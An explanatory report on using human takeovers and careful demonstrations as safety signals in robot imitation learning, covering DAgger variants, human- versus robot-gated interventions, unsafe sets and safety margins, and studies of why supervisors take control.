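# Human interventions and careful demonstrations as safety signals in robot learning

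## What takeovers and careful demonstrations can tell a robot about danger

In robot learning, engineers fit a robot's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. They fit a *policy*, a function (now usually a neural network) that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images, joint angles and distances to nearby objects, to what it does. Much of the data comes from people. A person can demonstrate a task by steering the robot through it while the robot records, or can watch the robot work on its own and take control when it makes a mistake.

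Engineers have good reason to look for safety information in both kinds of record, because safety is hard to write down. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes an off-road vehicle that has to avoid any ground that would flip it over. Nobody has a simple formula for identifying such ground from sensor readings, but an experienced driver steers around it, and the recording shows the path. A robot trained on that recording may learn the reason for the driver's caution, or only something that happened to be present whenever the driver was cautious, and an observer may see no difference until conditions change.

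A *human intervention* is any act by which a person overrides the robot while it runs, such as assuming control, blocking a single action or hitting the stop button. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the person assumes control and later hands it back, and what the person does in between is the *correction*. A system is *human-gated* if the person decides when to take control and *robot-gated* if the robot initiates the handover, for instance by asking for help.

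### Why copied behaviour drifts

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning on recorded pairs (oₜ, aₜ) of an observation and the demonstrator's action. Training searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ). The formula has no term for obstacles or harm. The method is decades old, but Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, still describe it as widely used, including for recent generalist policies that follow instructions in ordinary language.

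Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. A cloned policy's own actions undermine this assumption. If it steers a little too far to the left, the next camera image shows the corridor from a place where the demonstrator never stood. The policy has no examples from there, so it steers even worse. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot's own actions bring about is called *distribution shift*.

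*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the possible damage. If the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps with a cost of at most 1 each, then the clone's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The T is squared because the clone can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and a single mistake can spoil the steps that follow. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the excess can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. Cloning does this badly on some problems, so a better proof can't remove the square.

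Physical robots can fare worse. Braking force and steering angle vary continuously, so a clone practically never reproduces them exactly, and a bound based on the number of exact disagreements stops being informative. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's execution error can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert trajectories can avoid the exponential growth. These are worst cases, and the paper also shows that plain cloning works when the expert's data spread widely enough around the intended path.

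### DAgger: labels in the states the robot reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy and log the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may supply some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not fill the log with useless states.
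3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each logged state.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so bad steering can send the kart over the edge. A person supplied the steering, at about 1,000 data points per lap. More laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds with the same amount of data per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

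In their other game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The demonstrations therefore never showed Mario standing right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached that position themselves, received labels there and learned to get out. This is a simple example of a problem that every careful demonstrator creates, because an expert who always acts early gives the learner no data on acting late.

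DAgger also has a guarantee. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an excess cost of about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the states that the learners visited. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows with T rather than T². In the worst case, u itself grows with T, and the improvement over cloning disappears. Safety problems are close to that worst case, since no expert can recover from some mistakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that the guarantee depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm and the achievable error, and does not cover a finite dataset.

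*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two practices can prevent compounding error from growing exponentially, without repeated questions to an expert. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries it out without using new observations in between. This suffices when the robot's own dynamics are stable. When they aren't, the second practice is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include small recoveries. These recoveries help a robot stay near the demonstrated path, but they provide little information about states far from it, where the dangerous states lie if the demonstrator is careful.

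DAgger also has a practical drawback, which is that it asks people to say what they would do while they aren't driving. Takeovers avoid this by letting the person act, as in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human-gated variant of DAgger.

### Failure, the unsafe set and the safety margin

"Dangerous" can mean several things, and one example with invented numbers can separate them. A mobile robot moves at 1 m/s straight towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². A vehicle moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 0.25 m here. A demonstrator driving the robot brakes fully when the obstacle is 0.55 m away, so the robot stops 0.30 m short of it. Later sections reuse this example.

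The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. Here that means contact: the distance to the obstacle is zero.

The *unsafe set* contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, given how it moves. At 1 m/s, these are all the positions 0.25 m or less from the obstacle. A robot 0.20 m away at that speed hasn't hit the obstacle yet, but it can't avoid doing so. Control theorists call this set the *backward reachable tube*. In Qadri and colleagues' exact definition, a state is safe if some way of controlling the robot keeps it out of the failure set forever, even against the worst disturbance the model allows (such as wind or changes in friction). All other states, including those in the failure set, make up the unsafe set.

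Whether a state is unsafe depends on the robot's speed and its ability to brake or turn, as well as its position. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only about 0.06 m to stop, so 0.20 m is more than enough. Worn brakes that can decelerate at only 1 m/s² would extend the unsafe set at 1 m/s to 0.50 m. Qadri and colleagues computed the unsafe set for two simulated cars approaching the same round obstacle, one with a wide range of speed and turning commands and the other with less than half that range. The less agile car had the larger unsafe set, although the obstacle, and therefore the failure set, was the same for both.

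The *safety margin* is the amount by which a demonstrator stays clear of the unsafe set, measured as a distance, time, speed or force. In the example it is the distance d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v²/2a is the stopping distance. When braking begins, the margin is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 m. It stays at 0.30 m throughout the stop because, under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

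Physics determines the 0.25 m, but the demonstrator chose the 0.30 m, and the recording doesn't show why. They may have allowed for a slippery floor or slow reactions, or may just dislike being close to things. The reason matters when trying to recover the margin from data, because the three explanations call for different margins on a dry floor, with a faster controller, or with nobody on board.

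### What each signal contains

Suppose the robot drives itself while a person supervises. At 0.40 m from the obstacle, it is still moving at 1 m/s. The person takes over and brakes fully, and the robot stops 0.15 m short of the obstacle. The log records the robot's state, the moment of the takeover and the person's correction. The takeover shows that this person would not accept what the robot was doing at 0.40 m. Unlike the careful demonstration, the log also includes a robot moving at 1 m/s less than 0.55 m from the obstacle, along with a human response.

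Kelly and colleagues formalise the moment of takeover by assuming that the expert has a "permitted set" of states in mind and steps in when the robot leaves it. This is reasonable for the lane-driving task they studied, where the alternative was a collision, but not every takeover marks danger. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes human guidance as useful when a robot's exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive", and in *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observed volunteers taking over from robots whose progress had stalled. If the robot in the example had stopped 3 m from the obstacle and failed to move on, the supervisor might have grabbed the controls just as firmly. The safest conclusion to draw from a takeover is therefore only that the person would not let the robot carry on at that moment.

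*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) builds its method on the observation that both the presence and the absence of a human intervention carry information about how good the robot's state and action are. Inaction is weaker evidence than a takeover, though, because a supervisor who does nothing may approve of what the robot is doing or may be looking elsewhere.

Unlike a takeover, a careful demonstration shows only acceptable behavior. It can run for hours without including an example of what the demonstrator was avoiding. Experts also tend to steer clear of risky regions, so the data are thinnest where a mistake would do the most harm. Gao and colleagues similarly note that successful episodes alone may not teach a robot to recover. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had to infer unsafe trajectories because safe demonstrations contain none. Their work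 belongs to *constraint inference*, which uses demonstrations to estimate what states or actions the demonstrator was avoiding.

Qadri and colleagues prove a limit on what such an estimate can recover. Safe demonstrations alone cannot reveal whether an expert, while doing the task as well as possible, was avoiding only the failure set or the whole unsafe set that contains it. Entering the unsafe set leads to failure, so an expert who avoids failure must stay out of the unsafe set too, and an expert who stays out of the unsafe set also avoids the failure set inside it. Both problems therefore have the same best policies. In the example, a driver who thinks "don't touch the obstacle" and a driver who thinks "don't get within stopping distance" produce the same recording.

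But neither thought explains the 0.30 m. A driver who cared only about arriving quickly without contact would brake just before 0.25 m. Some further preference or worry produced the reserve, and the lemma does not cover it.

### Three rules that fit one recording

Suppose the scene also has a strip of tape across the floor 0.55 m in front of the obstacle, left over from an earlier use of the room. The demonstrator ignores the tape but happens to brake there on every run. A robot trained on these runs may have learned to keep a reserve of 0.30 m beyond whatever distance it needs to stop, to brake 0.55 m from an obstacle, or to brake at the tape.

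On the recorded runs, all three rules brake at the same instant, so the behaviour-cloning objective scores them equally. Neither low training error nor a test on more runs of the same kind can distinguish them. Their outcomes differ when the robot approaches at 2 m/s, which raises its stopping distance to 1 m. Under the reserve rule, the robot brakes at 1.30 m and stops with 0.30 m left. Under the 0.55 m rule, it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. The tape rule fails in the same way, and if a cleaner removes the tape, the robot does not brake at all.

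The demonstrator's reserve could be a fixed distance or a fixed time, and we cannot tell which from recordings made at a single speed. At 1 m/s, a reserve of 0.30 m is also 0.30 seconds of travel. A demonstrator who keeps 0.30 seconds in reserve would brake at 1.60 m when driving at 2 m/s.

The tape is a *correlate*, a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's cautious action in the data without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the term *causal confusion* for when a cloned policy relies on a correlate instead of the cause. To find out which rule a policy follows, we need a *controlled change*, where we deliberately change one factor and hold the others fixed. The causal literature also calls this an intervention, but here we use that word only for human acts. For example, we can move the tape while keeping the speed, brakes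 and obstacle the same, or raise the speed while leaving the tape in place.

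## Deciding who triggers a takeover, and what to record

Before collecting takeovers, an engineer has to settle who or what decides when control passes to the person. DAgger assigns control at random. At each time step, the robot carries out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. β usually falls from one round to the next, so the policy controls the robot more often.

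This causes no trouble when the expert is a planning program, which gives the same answer whether or not the robot acts on it. But people steer by turning the wheel, seeing what the car does and adjusting. Kelly and colleagues point out that with β = 0 the human expert gets no feedback, because the car never carries out their actions. With β between 0 and 1, the car responds at some steps and not at others, which feels like lag in the steering. People are sensitive to small delays and gradually change how they drive to compensate, so the labels end up recording how someone handles a car with faulty steering.

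They may also overcorrect. Pilots who sense that an automatic system is limiting their authority tend to push harder on the controls, and the aircraft can start to oscillate as pilot and system work against each other. Switching between two stable controllers in the wrong way can also make the combined system unstable. A larger β gives the person more authority, but at β = 1 the method is the same as behaviour cloning and has the same compounding errors. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory β always exists.

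### How HG-DAgger works

HG-DAgger lets the supervisor, rather than a coin flip, decide who has control. Let xₜ be the full state at time t, and let P be the permitted set, the states that the supervisor considers safe. The gating function g(xₜ) equals 1 when xₜ lies outside P and 0 when it lies inside. The policy controls the robot until g becomes 1, when the supervisor takes over and keeps uninterrupted control until they choose to hand it back. The log records P only indirectly, through the times of takeover and hand-back.

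Training starts from a cloned policy, because an untrained one would spend its time in states that no competent policy visits. In each later round (an *epoch*), the policy drives, and whenever the person sees it enter an unsafe region, they take over, steer back to safety and return control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the dataset, each paired with the policy's observation at that moment. The policy is then retrained on all the data collected so far.

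HG-DAgger therefore trains on only part of the log. It has no label for the action that provoked the takeover (later methods attach a penalty there) or for the long stretches when the person was content to watch. Its labels can also depend on information the policy lacks, which matters for this report's main question. The supervisor sees the full situation xₜ, while the policy receives only an observation oₜ. If the driver swerves because of something the sensors don't register, the dataset pairs the swerve with an observation that omits its cause.

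The policy in HG-DAgger is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same task and have their outputs combined. Those outputs tend to be similar where the networks have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. Kelly and colleagues measure *doubt* by how much the outputs differ. If the networks' steering commands have variance v₁ and their speed commands have variance v₂, the doubt is √(v₁² + v₂²).

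Each time the person takes over, the system logs the doubt at that moment. After training, the mean of the last quarter of the log becomes a threshold τ. Suppose eight takeovers produced these invented values, in order of time:

0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.30, 0.34

The last quarter is the last two values, so τ = (0.30 + 0.34)/2 = 0.32. The *estimated permitted set* is then all states with a doubt of at most 0.32. Averaging all eight values would have given about 0.55, so a state with a doubt of 0.45 would have counted as safe. Kelly and colleagues prefer the late takeovers because the policies that provoked them most closely resemble the final one.

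Because only a few takeovers determine the threshold, an inattentive supervisor can make it more permissive. If the supervisor had been slow on the eighth occasion and the doubt had risen to 0.60 before they acted, τ would be 0.45.

### The driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars about 30 m apart on a two-lane, one-way road. They trained an initial policy by behavior cloning on 10,000 human action labels, then refined it separately with more cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, each over five more epochs of 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger's last epoch yielded fewer labels because by then the policy was avoiding unsafe situations without human help.

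In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became erratic in the later epochs, when β had fallen and the policy was in control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had made the driver's labels worse.

They then tested τ by starting the trained policy on either side of it. The policy had 0.607×10⁻³ collisions per metre (about one every 1,650 m) when it started inside the estimated permitted set, compared with 7.533×10⁻³ (about one every 130 m) when it started outside. Road departures were 20 times as frequent when it started outside.

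So doubt predicts where this policy drives badly, but it is less clear that doubt measures danger. The allowed starting positions spanned 12 m from side to side on a road with two 3 m lanes, so at least half of that span was off the road. The driver would have supplied few examples from there, and starting on the verge makes the task harder anyway. Some of the twelvefold difference may come from these off-road starts.

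In a second check, Kelly and colleagues compared the threshold τ with the layout of the road. On 40 random arrangements of obstacles, τ was close to the best possible threshold for telling free space from occupied space (here, other cars and everything off the road). They note that free space only approximates safety. In the previous section's terms, they checked τ against the failure set, which is smaller than the unsafe set.

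The final test used a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person, who could see the simulated road, took control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little on-vehicle data to draw statistical conclusions, and treat the result mainly as a reason for further real-world evaluation. Their caution is justified, because the published rates imply only about a kilometre of driving each for the cloned policy and DAgger, and a policy that averages one collision per kilometre would still complete a given kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time.

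### Gates that use the robot's own doubt

HG-DAgger computes its threshold only after training, whereas a robot-gated method uses such a threshold during training to decide when the person should be in control.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the policy act only if its action is close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and the variance across its ensemble is low (the doubt rule). Otherwise, the robot carries out the expert's action.

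The discrepancy rule alone doesn't account for how close the robot is to danger. The same steering error can be harmless in an open field and disastrous beside a wall, so any single threshold is too strict in one place or too lax in the other. The doubt rule is meant to fill this gap. Menda and colleagues reason that experts prefer to stay away from failure, so a state that looks unlike the expert's data is more likely to be close to failure. Their gate therefore relies on the demonstrator's safety margin instead of direct information about where the danger is.

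When the task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright, the doubt rule let the policy act only near labeled states. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered regions where the policy and expert happened to agree, many of them dangerous. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced better policies than the discrepancy rule for the same loss in the score that policy and expert earned together. Neither test involved a human expert. HalfCheetah also has no strict definition of failure, so the combined score served as a proxy for safety there.

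The reasoning fails when the task itself leads close to danger. Take a robot that docks at a charging station every day. Its data include many states a few centimetres from a solid object, so its doubt there is low, but moving slightly too fast would cause a collision. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem of "bottleneck" states, and that they had no method for choosing the two thresholds. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert in this scheme as supplying an action at every time step, so a human expert would again have to steer with controls that only sometimes work.

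### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a second trigger to deal with bottlenecks. The first trigger is *novelty*, again measured as the variance across an ensemble. The second is *risk*. A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, discounted so that later success counts slightly less, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. When a ring is wedged against the side of a peg, for example, novelty may be low but risk high.

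Risk here means the risk of not finishing the task. A stuck robot therefore gets a high risk score even if it is harmless. The score can be low for a robot that brushes past someone's arm and then finishes quickly, unless the definition of success rules out such contact.

The engineer sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help, and the algorithm computes the thresholds. With a budget of 0.01, it sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. The robot takes back control only when the human's action is close to the policy's and the risk is below the median for the visited states. This rule is stricter than the one for requesting help, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

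Hoque and colleagues compared the method with HG-DAgger and two earlier robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger hands control to the person when a classifier predicts that the policy's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger extends it with a stricter rule for handing control back. The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg.

| Method | Who triggers | Success alone after training | Success with help available | Success during training |
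|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | person | 57/100 | 20/20 | 83/83 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 73/100 | 20/20 | 76/86 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 48/100 | 11/20 | 37/67 |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 24/100 | 17/20 | 48/73 |

Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's triggers cut its success rate without human help to 49 in 100. On a physical surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10. HG-DAgger did better in a simulated block-stacking task, with 56 successes in 100 to ThriftyDAgger's 52.

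Hoque and colleagues interpret the peg result as a sign that the robot's requests were at least as informative as takeovers an expert chose. Another possible explanation is that ThriftyDAgger collected more human labels. Over 10,000 steps of training, the person controlled the robot for about 4,150 steps under ThriftyDAgger and about 1,700 under HG-DAgger. The budget limits how often the robot requests help but not how long each takeover lasts, so ThriftyDAgger ended up with roughly 2.4 times as many new labels. A fair test of the timing would hold the number of labels constant.

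### Attention, missed dangers and reaction time

The main argument for robot gating is that it frees the person from watching. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of handovers in an episode, L is the time lost in each handover and I is the number of actions the person performs per handover. In successful training episodes on the peg task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per episode, compared with 1.49 and 20.3 for HG-DAgger. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less only if each handover takes more than about 38 time steps.

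But the formula leaves out watching, which is most of what an HG-DAgger supervisor does. In each of those episodes, the person also had to watch the robot control itself for another 97 steps. If watching a step takes anywhere near as much effort as controlling one, the supervisor's total effort is clearly lower with ThriftyDAgger.

The difference grows with the number of robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With robot-gated methods such as ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game between requests, while with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots. The three robots still completed more tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, averaging 9.2 compared with 5.1 for HG-DAgger.

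When an attentive person supervises one robot, human gating misses fewer problems than robot gating. Across training on the peg and block-stacking tasks, 207 of 208 episodes succeeded under the human-gated HG-DAgger, compared with 187 of 206 under the robot-gated ThriftyDAgger. LazyDAgger, also robot-gated, succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials, which is more worrying because a person was ready to help in every one. These figures count unfinished tasks, so they only hint at how often each gate would miss a real danger.

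A robot gate responds only to what its score measures, and newer scores have the same limitation. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from video. Its gate fires when estimated progress drops sharply over a short window or stops rising over a longer one. Because the estimate does not depend on the policy, the gate's settings can stay fixed when the policy is updated, whereas gates that rely on the policy's uncertainty need recalibration. On four simulated tasks, the gate's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failed runs in which it fired and the share of successful runs in which it did not fire) was at least 0.96.

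That is a strong result for detecting failure, but preventing harm also requires triggering a takeover in time. Progress drops after the glass has slipped from the gripper. A mobile robot that approaches its goal too fast could show rising progress right up to the collision. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a gate must request help early enough to avoid failure but selectively enough to limit human effort.

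Human gating depends on the supervisor reacting in time. Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. For the braking robot in the previous section, a supervisor with reaction time r must decide to intervene while the obstacle is still at least vr + v²/2a away. With r = 0.5 s, that distance is 0.75 m at 1 m/s and 2 m at 2 m/s.

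In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw such delays arise without prompting while people supervised simulated vehicles. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes they noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Late takeovers also taught the policy less about avoiding errors, because they show, for example, how to avoid hitting a tree rather than how to stay on the road.

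With robot gating, the person must still react quickly unless the robot can wait safely. In the three-robot study, robots stood idle until the person got to them, which is fine for an arm holding a ring. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s must request help 3.25 m before an obstacle if the person needs three seconds to look up from another task. Where a delay could cause harm, it makes more sense for the gate to trigger an automatic stop before calling the person. Kelly and colleagues propose something similar as future work, using the doubt threshold to pass control to a more conservative controller.

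### What to record

The meaning of a logged takeover depends on whether the person or the robot triggered it. A takeover triggered by the person is evidence of what they would not accept, while one triggered by the robot shows that a score crossed a threshold, and the person might have been happy to let the robot carry on. The same applies to the end of the takeover. In HG-DAgger, the hand-back marks a state that the supervisor considered safe enough, whereas in ThriftyDAgger the algorithm picks that moment. These differences can't be recovered later if the record contains only "takeover at 14:32".

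Gao and colleagues recommend recording the autonomous, human and resumed parts of an episode separately, along with the trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. The record for the supervisor who braked 0.40 m from the obstacle might look like this, though the hand-back is invented.

| Field | Entry in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in control, at each time step | policy version 12 until 0.40 m, then supervisor B | separates the policy's behaviour from the person's |
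| Proposed action | continue at 1 m/s | shows what the person overruled |
| Executed action | brake at 2 m/s² | provides the label for training |
| Trigger | person, by grabbing the controls; doubt at that moment 0.34 | shows whose judgement the takeover reflects |
| Outcome | stopped 0.15 m short, no contact | shows whether the correction worked |
| Hand-back | by the person, at rest, 1 m from the obstacle | marks a state the person accepted |

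To fill in the second row, the policy has to keep computing actions while the person drives. This matters most when the person only nudges the robot. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), human corrections blend with the policy's actions and no gate switches between them. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models a nudge as

a = (1 − α)·a_robot + α·a_exp,

where α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the robot proposes no braking, the person wants 2 m/s² and α is 0.3. The robot then brakes at 0.6 m/s², which takes 0.83 m to stop it from 1 m/s. A policy cloned from the executed action would learn this feeble braking as the expert's choice. If the log also holds the robot's proposal and α, an engineer can solve the equation for the 2 m/s² that the person wanted.

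The record of a takeover should include the seconds before it as well as the moment it happened, because a supervisor with a reaction time of half a second who grabs the controls at 0.40 m decided to do so at 0.90 m. Zhu and colleagues asked the expert afterwards roughly how late each takeover had been, reasoning that people usually know this in hindsight even if they can't give an exact number. The record should also include the reason for the takeover if the supervisor can give it, since Teegavarapu and colleagues observed that people also step in when progress stalls.

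The system itself can also delay a takeover. In *HELP* (2026), a system for supervising a fleet of robots, a takeover signal makes the robot discard the remaining actions in its current chunk and wait in standby until the operator's virtual-reality controls synchronise. A staff member on the floor can send the signal, and a remote operator then drives the robot. The log should therefore record separately who triggered the takeover, who performed the correction, when the signal was sent, and when the operator actually gained control.

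*Who Taught the Robot That?* extends the record to the training that follows. It stores the policy from before each update, along with the random seed and the number of training steps, so that an engineer can replay the updates in order and reproduce the deployed policy exactly. Without this record, nobody can trace a dangerous behavior back to the corrections that caused it.

The outcome field matters because intervention counts can mislead on their own. Gao and colleagues count an episode as assisted even if the robot finished it alone after the hand-back, and they note that fewer interventions are no improvement if failures increase. In the peg-insertion experiment, for example, LazyDAgger needed fewer takeovers during training than HG-DAgger (82 versus 124), but its robot completed 37 of 67 episodes, while HG-DAgger's completed all 83.

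## Working out why the human took over

A log records who took control, when, and what they did next. To learn about safety from it, an engineer also has to assume why the person took over. HG-DAgger assumes it was because the robot had left the permitted set. If people also take over for other reasons, a robot trained on this assumption will learn to avoid situations that were never dangerous.

### What supervisors reacted to in the Q-OIL study

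Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a related assumption, that people take over because the robot's current action is a bad one. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, such as picking up a can. They watched the workspace through two cameras and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

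To score the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, which gives a value V\*(s) for every state s. The only reward was for finishing, and each step of delay reduced it by 1%, so V\*(s) is roughly 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would still need. Q\*(s, a) is the corresponding value if the robot first takes action a.

People tended to take over after the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed. Progress here is V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ), the change in value over the last k steps, and the pattern held for every participant and every task. If people were reacting to bad actions, the robot's action should have compared worse with the best available one when they took over, but the ratio of the two actions' Q\* values was almost the same in takeover states as elsewhere.

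This finding is also a problem for the permitted set, which depends only on the robot's current position and speed. Suppose our braking robot has stopped 3 m from the obstacle. The supervisor is still waiting after one second but takes over after twenty. The robot's position and speed are the same at both moments, so no set of positions and speeds can explain the decision.

Comparing single actions has a weakness, though. An action that wastes two steps keeps about 98% of the best action's value, so the ratio will be close to 1 almost everywhere in a task where mistakes have minor consequences. Near the unsafe set, one action can decide the outcome. A robot moving at 1 m/s can still stop in time when it is 0.26 m from an obstacle, but not after another tenth of a second at that speed. The study's tasks had few such moments, because the worst possible outcome was a failed attempt in simulation.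 The study is good evidence that people take over when nothing is in danger, but it doesn't show how often danger would prompt takeovers in a hazardous job.

The instructions may also have influenced the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the participants were following a rule they had learned beforehand, the result partly reflects the study's protocol. The robot was also still learning, and probably stalled more often than a robot in service would.

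The corrections were often poor demonstrations of the task. After a typical human correction, the reference policy needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 for actions from ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the corrections, taken as whole segments, left the robot further from finishing than before. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

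V\* measures steps to completion and has no term for harm, so in these figures backing away from an obstacle counts as a mistake even when it is the right thing to do. In these tasks, though, most of the backward movement more likely came from clumsy control. Some corrections also followed a different plan from the robot's, for example grasping an object from the left when the policy eventually settled on grasping it from the right.

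### A model of when people intervene

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding about progress into a model of a supervisor. The probability of an intervention at time t is

- α, if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ
- β, otherwise.

They searched for the window k and threshold δ that best predicted real interventions, which gave k = 9 steps and δ = −0.158. They set α = 0.599 and β = 0.377 from the rates in the human data.

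The fitted model doesn't count a robot that stands still as stalled, because its progress is zero and the threshold is −0.158. To count as stalled, a robot 50 steps from finishing would have to fall back to about 80 steps within the window, which sounds more like dropping the can than hesitating over it. "Stalled progress" is therefore a loose description of what the model detects, and a setback that large could accompany danger as well as harmless failure.

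On held-out human data, the model based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual interventions. A model based on the quality of the current action identified 45%, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. Random guessing at the human intervention rate scored 8.4% on both measures. Recent progress is the best of the three predictors, but it is still a weak guide to any individual takeover.

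The model did much better at predicting which learning algorithms work with real people. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks, in 48 runs, and Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then replaced the people with simulated supervisors. The progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking (Spearman's ρ = 1.0). A supervisor that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and one that intervened at random favoured a different method. An engineer who tests algorithms with simulated people that intervene for unrealistic reasons may therefore choose one that works less well with real people.

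The perfect score is limited evidence. It covers six algorithms and a human ranking from four people, and it requires only the order to match, not the success rates. It also doesn't show that the model correctly explains why anyone intervened.

### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers face physical danger, but they also take over for other reasons. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues gave drivers in southwestern Germany a car for a week of commuting. The drivers steered while the car controlled its own speed, using map data and following other vehicles with a radar and camera. The final dataset covers 17 drivers, 92.8 hours and 3,335 annotated interventions, or about one every 100 seconds. The interventions include changes to the set speed as well as takeovers with the pedals.

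The drivers' reasons fell into three groups: the car had reached a situation it was not designed to handle, it had incorrect map or sensor data, or, most often, the driver preferred something else. In one example, the driver pressed the accelerator because the car slowed more than they liked in a bend. An algorithm that assumes every takeover marks danger would label the slow cornering as unsafe and could teach the car to take bends faster.

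These groups don't separate dangerous situations from harmless ones, however. The car could not respond to red lights or give way to crossing traffic, so braking for either went into the first group even if it prevented a crash. Correcting a wrong speed limit could matter for safety or only for comfort. The study shows that preference is a frequent reason for taking over, but we can't determine from its categories what share of takeovers prevented harm.

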